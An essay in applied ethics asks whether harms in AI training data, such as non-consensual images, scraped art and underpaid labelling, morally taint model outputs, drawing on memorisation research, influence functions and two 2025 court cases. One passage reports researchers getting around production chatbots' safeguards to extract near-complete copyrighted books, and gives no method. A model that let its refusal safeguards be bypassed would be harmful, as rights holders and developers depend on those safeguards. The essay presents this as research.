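# Do harms embedded in training data taint the ethical status of model outputs?

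## What could it mean for an output to be tainted?

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images, sound or video from very large collections of examples. Some of those examples exist, or ended up in the collection, because someone was wronged. Voyeurs photographed women on beaches, companies copied books and paintings without asking, and contractors paid people very little to sort disturbing material. Most of what the models produce has no visible connection to these wrongs. Whether the wrongs still morally taint the output is a question in applied ethics, related to older disputes over stolen goods, unethical medical research and illegally obtained evidence.

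*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) tallied 210 answers, and respondents raised ethical concerns in 45 of them. Many of these concerns were about energy use or distrust of the industry, but some respondents called the training of AI "basically theft". One participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study with queer artists, thought a model trained on a consensual dataset "more ethical" than one trained on stolen data. Both remarks are about how developers got their data. It is less clear what they imply about a particular picture or paragraph, and the word "tainted" tends to hide the difference between judging how the data was obtained and judging the output.

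### How data become outputs

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which start out roughly random. The developer also turns each training example into numbers. A digital photograph, for instance, becomes a grid of points, each with values from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A training program works through the examples, checks how well the current weights predict them, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough rounds, the weights capture patterns across the whole collection.

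*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of copyright, illustrates the result with an unfinished sentence: "In the summer, I like to go to the". "Beach" is a likely ending, because people often write it near "summer", and "slopes" is an unlikely one. "Pool" may be about as likely as "beach", so the software chooses between them partly at random. An image generator asked several times for a cat in a striped hat likewise returns a different cat each time.

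A trained model can still produce outputs if the developer deletes all of its training data (the texts, images and human judgements used to compute its weights). The data can therefore affect an output only through the weights. Sometimes the weights retain enough of an item for the model to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Otherwise, the item's contribution is an adjustment to the weights, combined with adjustments from a great many other items.

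Lee and colleagues divide the process into eight stages. People create works; someone converts them into data; someone compiles the data into a dataset; a developer trains a model on it; the same developer or another fine-tunes the model for a special purpose; a business deploys it as a service; users generate outputs. The eighth stage, alignment, adjusts the model using ratings of its outputs and can happen before or after deployment. Five parties matter most morally: the person wronged, the data collector, the developer, the deploying business and the user. One company may fill several of these roles, but they are still worth distinguishing. A student who asks for an essay outline, for example, did not scrape the training data. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) asks whether universities should restrict students' use of AI, and insists that whether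 anyone takes part in something objectionable depends heavily on which agent one has in mind.

### Three kinds of acquisition wrong

An acquisition wrong is a wrong that someone commits against another person in making, taking or labelling training data. Three kinds dominate the debate.

Non-consensual imagery covers pictures of abuse, nudity or intimate moments taken or shared without the consent of the person shown. Whoever took or shared the picture had often done wrong, and sometimes committed a crime, before any AI developer used it.

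Scraped creative work is art, writing or music that developers copied from the internet. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) notes that the creators have often neither agreed to this nor been paid, which is why critics call it theft. Defenders reply that a model encodes statistical patterns rather than copies, and that human artists also learn from one another's work, so it is disputed whether a wrong occurred.

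Exploited labour concerns the people who label data or rate a model's answers. de Fine Licht cites workers in Kenya and Nigeria who dealt with traumatic material for as little as $1.50 an hour, and *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) adds that many such workers have little or no mental health support. The complaint is about the terms on which workers agreed to supply the labels, not about data being taken from anyone.

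All of this is separate from whether the content itself is bad. A publisher might license a novel full of racial slurs to a developer with the agreement of everyone who has a claim on the text, and the slurs may still teach the model to produce more of them. A family photo of a child is harmless to look at, but someone who copied it from a private album would have wronged the family. A filter for offensive language would remove the novel and keep the photo, while a consent rule would do the opposite. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) treats personal information and hate speech in training data as separate problems. Consent also doesn't guarantee harmless outputs. Another artist in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* felt that asking permission would make generative AI "a lot more ethical", but still worried that people might use the resulting models to make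 images derogatory to others.

### The blood-diamond comparison

*Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) was an early and explicit statement that wrongs committed in acquiring data carry over to what is later made from it. The paper audited ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that had shaped a decade of research on image recognition, and concentrated on a widely used subset of well over a million. Face-detection software found people in 83,436 of the images. Prabhu and Birhane counted no consensual images in the collection.

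To find the worst cases, they ran a classifier that scores pictures for sexual content and shortlisted categories with high average scores, such as bikini, miniskirt and brassiere. Five volunteers then checked about 7,000 images by hand. They all agreed on 61 (the paper's summary card gives 62), which they sorted into voyeuristic beach photographs, upskirt pictures, exposed private parts and pornography.

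That is fewer than one image in 20,000. The count is a minimum, because the volunteers saw only the shortlist and a single dissent was enough to exclude a picture. Not all 61 are clear cases of wrongful acquisition, however. One, from the kimono category, turned out to be an art photograph by Nobuyoshi Araki, and Prabhu and Birhane say that context matters in such a case. Their stated objection was to the lack of consent, not to what the pictures show. Using commercial face-search engines, they could also easily match women in the voyeuristic photographs, including teachers, to their real names and jobs. The public dataset therefore exposed these women to harm whether or not anyone trained a model on it.

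The same paper drew attention to Tiny Images, a set of 79 million small pictures whose labels included racial slurs. Some of the slurs were attached to photographs of real people, so bad content and missing consent occurred together. The curators withdrew the dataset after press coverage. Birhane (2021) credits the withdrawal to the audit in *Automating Ambiguity*, a doctoral thesis that repeats the blood-diamond comparison.

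Blood diamonds are stones that armed groups mine and sell to pay for war. Prabhu and Birhane proposed that a model trained on a "tainted" dataset raises the same kind of moral problem as jewellery made with these stones or carvings made from poached ivory, and that the problem extends to every application built on the model. They chose computer-generated art as their example because it looks innocent. Users of one art website, Artbreeder, had made more than 64 million images by late June 2020.

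In an appendix, the two authors describe one more picture, a colourful abstract they made by using Artbreeder to blend the ImageNet categories bikini, brassiere and comic book. They report selecting images of children from the swimwear and underwear categories. They then asked volunteers online to critique the artwork, and nobody guessed where it came from. The paper prints six replies. A data scientist wrote only "Futurism", one person saw a horned creature in a crucifix pose, and another thought of a bee and tropical flowers with nightmarish masks hidden among them.

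This is weak evidence. It shows that viewers cannot tell a model's history from a picture, which is worth knowing. But the volunteers were not shown a second picture, made from data that people had agreed to give, for comparison. The reported settings are weights on whole categories, so the exercise cannot show whether any particular photograph influenced the picture. The paper also doesn't mention anyone going back to ask the six commenters whether the truth changed their opinion of the work.

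Prabhu and Birhane's blood diamond analogy also seems to involve two different kinds of taint. A blood diamond looks like any other diamond, even under a microscope, and the usual case against buying one is that the money reaches an armed group and pays for more violence. Yet Prabhu and Birhane also write of "problematic residues" and of a wrong that trickles down into the finished artwork, as if some of it were in the picture. The argument about money fits AI art only partly. Nobody who makes an image on Artbreeder pays the voyeur who took the beach photograph, although a fee may well reach a developer who will gather more data in the same way. The argument about residues is a claim about what the weights retain, which the comparison with diamonds doesn't help us assess.

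### Five claims and a teapot

Suppose a developer trained an image generator on hundreds of millions of pictures, including some photographs of abuse. A user asks for a white teapot on a wooden table and gets one. This example separates the issues better than the appendix artwork does, because the request has nothing to do with the suspect categories. Someone who calls the teapot picture tainted could be making any of five claims.

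- The output contains or repeats the wrong.
- Using the output makes the user complicit.
- Keeping the gain from it is unjust.
- Using it disrespects the victims.
- The law should exclude it.

The claim that an output repeats the original harm is the hardest of these to believe about the teapot. The abuse photographs may have shifted the model's weights a little, and so perhaps the curve of the spout, but no victim appears in the picture and looking at it doesn't intrude on anyone. If the same model reproduced a victim's face, the claim would be plainly true. The claim therefore has to be judged separately for each output, which a general statement that "the model is tainted" fails to do.

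Complicity is responsibility for another's wrong through contributing to it, joining in it or endorsing it, and only people can be complicit, not the pictures they generate. Suppose two users generate identical pictures of a teapot. One pays a monthly subscription to a developer who knowingly continues to scrape abuse sites. The other runs a free downloaded copy of the model at home, years after the developer closed. If paying for a practice is what makes someone complicit, only the subscriber is. If merely taking part is enough, perhaps both are. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, but the picture's appearance is irrelevant on both.

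A person can profit from a wrong without contributing to it, so unjust gain needs separate treatment. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the case of a company that builds a voice generator from thousands of people's recordings. The income goes to the company and its customers, while the speakers, without whom there would be no product, get nothing. A shop that sells prints of the teapot may be in a similar position even if its owner has never heard of the abuse images. That would not settle whether the shop owes the victims anything. Barry and Wiens (2014) describe two people whose income rises because of a terrorist's bomb, and think it far-fetched that this gives them a special duty to the victims. The subscriber who deletes the teapot straight away, by contrast, has gained almost nothing but may still be complicit.

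Whether an act is disrespectful depends on what it expresses. In the nearest developed argument, *When Artists Fall*, Archer and Matheson argue that honouring an artist who has behaved immorally can serve to condone the behaviour. The argument applies only loosely to AI, since someone who wants a picture of a teapot honours nobody. The disrespect is easier to see if a firm knows about the abuse photographs in the training data, has heard the victims object, and still hangs the teapot picture in its lobby to celebrate the model. The firm treats the victims' injury as if it did not count, and would do so even if the print earned nothing and led to no further abuse. A user who knows none of this expresses no such attitude.

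The law may exclude an output for reasons such as deterring others from collecting data in the same way. One could therefore support an order to destroy a model and still think that someone who had already made a teapot with it did nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that whether an output counts as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, can depend on how the developer assembled the training dataset. They think courts could reach outcomes ranging from no copyright liability to shutting generative AI down. A court could also decline to exclude an output that most people would be ashamed to use.

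Someone might reject all five claims and still find the teapot unpleasant to own. Psychologists call this magical contagion. People act as though a person's essence could pass into an object. In an experiment that Oxford University Press (2020) recounts on its blog, researchers asked subjects to imagine that a sweater had belonged to someone evil, such as Hitler, and then to try it on. Most were reluctant, even though they had only imagined the connection.

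## How much of any one training item is left in an output?

A training item leaves a trace in a model's weights that researchers can partly measure. A model can reproduce a memorised item almost in full. Any other item has only a diffuse influence, making outputs very slightly different from what they would have been without it.

### Books in the weights

Books make good test material because anyone with a copy can check an output against the text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles.

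Cooper and colleagues started with a passage of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, since a token is a word or part of a word. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters along and repeated this until they reached the end of the book. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. A model with a 90% chance of producing each correct token would get all 50 right about once in 200 attempts. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least one in a thousand, and then calculated how much of each book was in extracted passages.

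For Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages passed this test, but results varied enormously between books. The extracted passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and nearly all of *1984*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data, coverage was below 0.4% in every model. Most of the 200 books had coverage closer to that of *Sandman Slim* than to that of Harry Potter. Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and got back almost the entire 304-page Harry Potter book, mostly with small formatting differences.

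Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these systems on thirteen books in August and September 2025. They supplied the first sentence or so of a book and repeatedly asked for more, counting only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two systems, and then obtained 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

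These are the striking cases. Most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text, and attempts on a novel published after the models were trained recovered nothing. The Claude run cost about $120, far more than a paperback. All four systems date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a chatbot's refusal to recite a book is no evidence that the book is absent from its weights.

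### How long a match has to be

A model can also match a text by accident, and researchers disagree about how to rule this out. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports testing three leading models on 81 books. The researchers fine-tuned each model on other books, prompted it with plot summaries of the test book, and collected 100 completions for every excerpt. Their highest figures suggested that a model could reproduce 85–90% of a book.

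Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects those figures. The original researchers counted any run of five or more matching words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A capable model could write "two cups on the table" without having seen the book, especially if the summary in the prompt mentions cups and a table. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, as a check, the model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they described as near zero. Cooper accepts that the study also found some genuine extraction, including one run of around 460 words. Cooper has helped develop rival measures, but the objection seems right. The study didn't run the same procedure on books too new to be in the training data, which would have been the obvious check.

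*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures memorisation by comparing how often a model completes passages from its training data with how often it completes similar passages written later. When given the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable prose. With 50-token continuations, accidental matches almost disappeared.

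The same team compared older books with recent ones by the same authors. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The least probable memorised passages were only slightly more probable than the most probable passage of the newer book's own prose. At a thousand attempts a second, they would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear. It is hard to see how such a passage could taint an output, since nobody will ever read it in one, but it may still matter to a court deciding whether the model itself is a copy.

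### Why some items stick

Repetition is the best-known cause of memorisation. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still complete passages of the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which are all over the internet. Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, where the seven largest models had memorised the same two famous passages, regardless of which company built them. Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it, according to *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026). Exact repetition is not the only cause. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites evidence that models memorise simple text more readily than complicated text.

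The comparative analysis found that each doubling of model size raises the share of memorised sequences by a roughly similar amount. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger models also memorise a given sequence earlier in training, even when the data have no pattern to learn. This is a tendency across many texts and may not hold for a particular one. On a strict test, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced less of *Sandman Slim* than Pythia 12B did, although Pythia is about a sixth of the size.

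A model can predict a commonplace sentence from thousands of similar ones, so it needs to retain little about any of them. It can predict an unusual surname or a distinctive face well only by storing something specific to it, and a single appearance may not be enough for that. The items most likely to reappear in an output are therefore probably distinctive ones that occur many times in the training data. If so, the people at greatest risk include victims whose abuse images circulated most widely.

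### Measuring influence

Most training items never reappear. To ask what they contributed, researchers imagine training the model again without one item and comparing the results:

influence of z on x = L(x; θ₋z) − L(x; θ)

Here z is the training item and x is the output. θ stands for the weights after training on everything, and θ₋z for the weights after training on everything except z. The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts something. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to x, so an unlikely output has a high loss. A positive influence means that z made the output more likely.

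Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every item. A formula called an influence function estimates the answer from the finished model:

influence of z on x ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(x; θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z; θ)

Here n is the number of training items. The gradient ∇L(z; θ) lists how quickly the loss on z would change as each weight changed, and ∇L(x; θ) is the same list for the output. The Hessian, H, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into an amount of movement. The ᵀ turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number. An item therefore has a large influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that matters to the output and in which the average training loss curves only slightly. Because the formula divides by n, the typical influence is tiny.

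The formula assumes that training has reached a local minimum of a smooth loss function and that leaving out one item moves that minimum only slightly. Large models meet these assumptions imperfectly. Their Hessians are also far too large to store. A model with 70 billion weights would have a Hessian with 70 billion rows and 70 billion columns, so practical methods add further approximations.

A simple hypothetical case can be worked out exactly. In a dataset of 3 billion sentences, one million begin with "In the summer, I like to go to the", and 300,000 of those end with "beach". A very crude model has a single relevant weight, the probability of "beach" after this opening. Training sets it to 30%.

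Removing one of the "beach" sentences lowers the probability to 299,999 divided by 999,999, or 29.99993%, and raises the loss on "beach" by about 0.0000023. The formula gives the same answer. Both gradients are −1/0.3, or about −3.33, and their product is 11.1. The curvature, averaged over all 3 billion sentences, is about 0.00159. Dividing 11.1 by this gives 7,000, and dividing 7,000 by 3 billion gives 0.0000023.

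If all 300,000 sentences are left out, the model never writes "beach", even though they make up only 0.01% of the dataset. Their separate influences add up to only about 0.7, which corresponds to a fall from 30% to 15%. The sum is too low because each remaining sentence matters more as the others are removed. A real model would learn something about beaches from other sentences, so it would probably still write the word, but adding up single influences can mislead there too.

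An item's content can appear in an output even when that item had almost no influence on the model. If a dataset contains a thousand copies of a psalm, leaving out one changes practically nothing because 999 remain, yet the model may reproduce the psalm word for word.

### Negligible parts and a decisive whole

A developer might tell an illustrator who objects to the use of one drawing that the model would have been practically the same without it. This may well be true, but the developer could say it just as truthfully to every other illustrator, photographer and writer in the dataset, and without all of their work there would be no model.

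Similarly, when a candidate wins an election by 10,000 votes, no single supporter changed the result, but the supporters together did. The developer's reply is a good answer to an illustrator who says that the model depends on her drawing in particular, but a poor one if she says that it depends on drawings taken without permission, hers among them. The illustrator also can't infer from the importance of the whole collection that an appreciable part of her drawing is in every picture the model makes.

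A lot then depends on which items are grouped together. If the developer of the imaginary image generator had left out every photograph of abuse, the teapot would probably look much the same, since those photographs were a small part of the data and had little to do with teapots. If the developer had left out every picture used without permission, there might be no generator. A voyeur's photograph of a woman on a beach belongs to both the small group of voyeuristic pictures and the huge group of pictures taken without consent. Its contribution looks trivial when it is counted with the first group and indispensable when it is counted with the second, and the mathematics doesn't determine which grouping to use.

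One sensible rule is to group items by the decision that brought them into the training data. If a company decided to copy everything it could reach, it made one choice affecting millions of people, and it seems evasive to defend that choice one picture at a time. The rule works less well for the voyeur's offence, which was a separate act by someone else. It also helps more in judging the developer's conduct than in working out what is in the teapot picture.

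### Two courts on what a model contains

Copyright law has had to deal with part of this question because it gives owners rights over copies. In *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint*, Belkadi and Jasserand (2023) criticized legal scholars for arguing from supposed traces of data in models without experiments to show what a model contained. In November 2025, two European courts considered the point within about a week of each other, on very different evidence.

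Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice decided the London case, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, on 4 November 2025. Getty licenses photographs, and Stability AI makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, there was evidence that Stability had used Getty's pictures in training, but probably in the United States. Getty therefore relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy" in the UK. It argued, according to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), that making the model's weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright.

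Smith rejected this. She accepted that training on Getty's works had altered the weights, but wrote that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The two sides had agreed that the weights held no visual information from the training images, so the court did not have to rule on memorisation. The decision is therefore weak evidence on whether image generators ever memorise.

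According to expert evidence in the case, which Sookman (2025) reproduces, a training dataset of about 220 terabytes is far too large to fit into the weights. Stable Diffusion therefore cannot have kept every picture, though it could have kept a few. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with an early version, using the captions of heavily duplicated training pictures, and found about a hundred near-copies. Getty won a limited trade mark claim because some outputs carried its iStock watermark. The watermark seems to come from a whole category of pictures, since a model could learn it from many stock photographs without retaining any one of them.

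In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. Ahmed and colleagues report that the court held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its outputs can be infringing copies. Popular lyrics are the kind of text that models tend to memorise because they are short and appear on many websites.

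The two decisions are less contradictory than they look, because the courts considered different facts and applied different rules. In one case a chatbot had output lyrics, while in the other the parties agreed that no pictures were stored. Neither decision treats a slight shift in the weights as a copy, so someone whose work had only a diffuse influence on a model would gain little from either.

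Both cases went to appeal. OpenAI's was pending in January 2026. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, but Popple and Acton (2026) note that she refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark findings. She thought Getty's appeal had a real prospect of success because "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on how to read the statute, as quoted by Chambers and Partners. The Court of Appeal was due to hear it in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The same month, an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested in a separate case that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

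## Why might an output carry no moral trace of its origin?

A training item can change an output without making it morally worse. In the teapot example, photographs of abuse may have altered the curve of the spout, but anyone who calls the picture tainted still has to explain why that causal influence matters morally. Some people hold the no-taint view, that no such explanation will work. They think that whoever took, shared and collected the photographs did wrong, but that the picture of the teapot is no morally worse for it.

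In *There Is No Such Thing as Ethical or Unethical AI*, the film-maker Moonlight (2025) defends a view close to the claim that outputs carry no moral trace of their origin. Moonlight compares AI with cameras and printing presses and thinks the ethical questions are mainly about how people use it. This view is easier to hold because Moonlight also sees nothing wrong in training on publicly available material. It is harder to accept that training involved a serious wrong and still deny that the wrong affects the output. The professional sound designers interviewed for *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences* (2026) would probably reject both positions, since they thought it reasonable to hold back from using tools whose developers could not show that they had cleared the rights to their training data.

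### Wrongs and wrongdoers

The no-taint view starts from the idea that only someone who can choose can do wrong. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, illustrates this idea in a passage translated in the Steinsaltz Center's *Avodah Zarah Daf 54b*. A philosopher asks the sage Rabban Gamliel why God takes vengeance on people who worship idols but not on the idols. Gamliel replies that if a prince named his dog after his father, the king, and swore oaths by it, the king would be angry with the prince, not the dog.

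People who call an output tainted usually mean that its past gives us a reason to avoid it, not that it is guilty. A photograph or a model is no more to blame than the dog, but it can have that sort of past without having chosen it.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when the origin is irrelevant. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that whether the cat is on the mat depends entirely on where the cat is, regardless of whether a priest or a convict believes it. The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) discusses people who argue against smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. Their argument fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and we would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

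If a chatbot gives the correct boiling point of water, the answer is no less true because badly paid workers rated similar answers. Similarly, the Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that bad conduct by scientists does not by itself make their data wrong.

Klement thinks origins are sometimes relevant to truth. If someone formed a belief about a cat by a highly reliable method, such as looking at it from a few feet away in daylight, the belief is probably true. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from one doesn't show that the belief is false, because an origin would show that only if the method were usually wrong.

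Exploited labour could matter by making a model less reliable. If a contractor gives workers three seconds to label each picture, many of them will guess, and a model trained on their guesses deserves less trust. But the guessing causes that problem, and equally careful labels would be just as reliable whatever the workers were paid.

The genetic fallacy is a weaker objection when the output is a picture. A picture of a teapot is neither true nor false, and people who call it tainted are not denying that it shows a teapot. Some descriptions are also about history. A bicycle is stolen because of how someone got it, and a buyer who refuses it for that reason makes no logical mistake. Calling such reasoning fallacious requires first showing that history is irrelevant to the kind of judgement in question, and people disagree about whether it is irrelevant to moral judgements about outputs.

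### Children and stolen wheat

The argument from innocent products is meant to fill this gap. A child conceived through rape has the same moral standing as anyone else, even though the child would not exist without a terrible crime. The causal link between that crime and the child is far closer than the link between a single training photograph and a generated picture of a teapot. If the crime does not taint the child, it seems strange that a small fraction of the files in a dataset should taint the picture.

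The argument goes back at least to Augustine, who wrote in a discussion of marriage in the early fifth century that people can live good lives whatever their parents did, because God creates every human being. He added that the good children of adulterers do not justify adultery. Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, similarly separates a decision from the value of what comes of it. In one case, a young girl decides to have a child although she ought to have waited. Her love for the child later makes it impossible for her to regret the decision, but the decision was still wrong.

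A child, however, is a person. Shunning someone for a parent's crime wrongs a person who did nothing, while deleting a generated picture of a teapot wrongs nobody. The example of the child refutes the principle that everything that comes from a wrong is tainted, but not a narrower principle that applies only to things.

In one case from the Talmudic passage, a thief steals wheat and plants it. By right the wheat should not grow, but the world follows its course and the thief will face judgement later. This explains why stolen wheat grows, but leaves open whether a neighbour who knows about the theft should buy the bread made from it.

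On the same page, the rabbis discuss objects that do pass on a forbidden status. If someone trades an idol for another item, that item is forbidden too. If the owner then trades that item for a third, opinions differ on whether the third is forbidden. Produce of the Sabbatical year, when farmland must rest, follows a different rule. If someone exchanges such produce for meat, the meat for fish and the fish for wine, the produce and the wine have the special status, while the meat and fish have lost it.

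These rules concern ritual status, and nobody has to adopt them for AI. But anyone who thinks taint passes from a photograph to a dataset to a model to a picture needs a rule for where it stops, and it is hard to say what that rule should be.

### Bone, wood and Lincoln's pen

Elliot's *Faking Nature* gives a strong example of an object that seems spoiled by its history. Elliot imagines treasuring a beautiful, delicate carving, then discovering that it was made from the bone of a person killed to supply it. The carving looks the same, but Elliot would now regard it as "in some sense sullied". The essay is mainly about mining companies that promise to restore the dunes they dig up. Elliot argues that two things can be exactly alike and still differ in value because they came about differently, as a Vermeer differs from a perfect replica.

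A review, also called *Faking Nature*, objects that people may value one thing more than another even when it isn't more valuable. That is fair, although few people would be satisfied with calling their horror at the carving just a preference.

But the carving is also part of a victim's body. Suppose a second sculptor learns the technique by studying a hundred carvings, one of them made of this bone, and then carves a bird in lime wood. The murder contributed something to the bird, but it is much less clear that anyone should feel about the bird as Elliot does about the bone. An output that reproduces a victim's photograph is like the bone carving, and the teapot is like the bird.

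Some philosophers hold that an object's history can make it valuable for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen defend a general claim of this kind in *A Distinction in Value*. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. By the same reasoning, a bad history could presumably make a picture worse.

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker rejects the example of Lincoln's pen. A thing has value for its own sake only if that value doesn't come from the value of something else. The pen's value comes from the good that Lincoln did with it, so Tucker concludes that it has sentimental value instead.

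A defender of the no-taint view could likewise argue that the bone carving is bad only because the killing was bad. Sentimental value can still give people reasons to act. A museum would be foolish to throw away the pen, and the victim's family could reasonably ask to bury the carving. But those reasons depend on what the object means to particular people, and the teapot picture probably means nothing to anyone hurt by the photographs.

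### Does everything have a tainted past?

If a wrong in a thing's history were enough to taint it, very little would be untainted. Armies spread languages, forced labourers built roads, and anatomists learned from bodies stolen from graves. *From which it was carved*, an essay on medieval ivories, describes a Virgin and Child in the Walters Art Museum that dates from the seventh or eighth century. According to the museum label, the carving's curve follows the shape of the tusk. The label omits the planned hunt that presumably supplied the ivory. Someone who condemns an object for its history should also explain how they judge this carving and the English language, which armies helped to spread.

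This argument shows only that a past wrong is not sufficient for taint, though it might be when combined with some further condition. One can also accept the supposedly absurd conclusion. Wallace thinks that loving someone commits us to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist, possibly including atrocities. If the person's ancestors met in a refugee camp, for instance, the person would not exist without the war. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Wallace's *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books, calls this view an extravagance and suggests "a statute of limitations" on how far into the past our affirmation reaches.

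Another possibility is that taint comes in degrees. Knowing that one image generator is much more tainted than another might help someone choose between them, whereas knowing that everything is tainted would not. The critic then has to say what makes one worse, and the answer will probably be some way in which a new AI model differs from an old road.

### Time, victims and alternatives

The most obvious difference is that developers copied books and pictures within the past few years, whereas the people who built Roman roads died long ago. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, argues that changed circumstances can remove an injustice, though the passage of time alone can't. Suppose several groups on a plain each have a waterhole, and one group greedily forces its way into another's. Then a drought dries up all the other waterholes nearby. The intruders are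 now entitled to share the water, although the group they invaded may still deserve compensation.

The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson replies that the wrongs against Indigenous people that Waldron has in mind are ongoing (abstract in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”*, 2011). *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) also defends redress against Waldron's argument.

Circumstances have not changed in this way for most artists, but they might if hospitals came to depend on a model so heavily that switching it off would kill patients. Waldron considers a version of the story in which the invasion itself leaves the intruders' small children too far from other water to survive the journey, and even then the children may drink. By the same reasoning, the hospitals could keep using the model whatever its developer had done, though the developer could still owe the artists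 money. So whether a wrong can still be remedied matters more than how recently it happened.

Many of the people wronged are also alive. In an example from Bernard Williams, a painter loosely based on Gauguin abandons his wife and children and does his best work in the South Seas. According to Nagel, Wallace thinks the painter cannot simply be glad of his choice, because the people he wronged still exist and still have a complaint. An illustrator whose drawings a developer copied is in a similar position to the family. But the family's complaint is against the painter, and one can accept all of it and still think there is nothing wrong with the paintings.

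A critic might instead argue that taint depends on traceability. Nobody can name the people who were harmed in making English a world language, but a researcher can sometimes show that a model has memorised a particular photograph. This supports a complaint about outputs that reproduce the photograph. As a general test, though, traceability has the odd result that a developer could avoid taint by copying from so many people that no single contribution was detectable.

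Another difference is that the slaveholders who profited from a road are dead, while an AI company may still collect subscriptions every month. That continuing gain may be a good reason to make the company pay. But if the company gave the model away, the gain would stop, and the picture of the teapot would look the same and have the same history. It would be strange if the picture became morally cleaner.

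Finally, people can't do without language or roads, but they can often choose another image generator. When Adobe launched Firefly in March 2023, it claimed to have trained the model only on legal and ethical sources. *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that 5% of the training data came from another image generator. Whether this undermines Adobe's claim depends partly on whether the other generator's outputs were tainted, which is the point in dispute. In any case, having an alternative affects whether someone has an excuse for using a tainted product, but it doesn't change whether the product is tainted, just as bread is still stolen even if a starving person may be right to eat it.

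These differences are good reasons to treat a new model differently from an old road. Most of them are reasons to demand something of a developer or a user, and they would apply even if the outputs were untainted.

### What remains to object to

Someone who holds the no-taint view can therefore judge developers severely. Augustine says that a person who seizes land unjustly doesn't justify the seizure by giving generous alms from the harvest. Likewise, a developer can't excuse copying private photographs by pointing to the useful pictures that people make with the model. On this view, victims can still claim compensation, and anyone can condemn an output for the harm it does now.

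The no-taint arguments count most clearly against one of the five things "tainted" might mean, that every output contains or repeats the original wrong. They don't refute the other four, which are about what people or courts do rather than what is in the picture. For example, a user might be wrong to pay for the teapot picture even though nothing is wrong with the picture itself.

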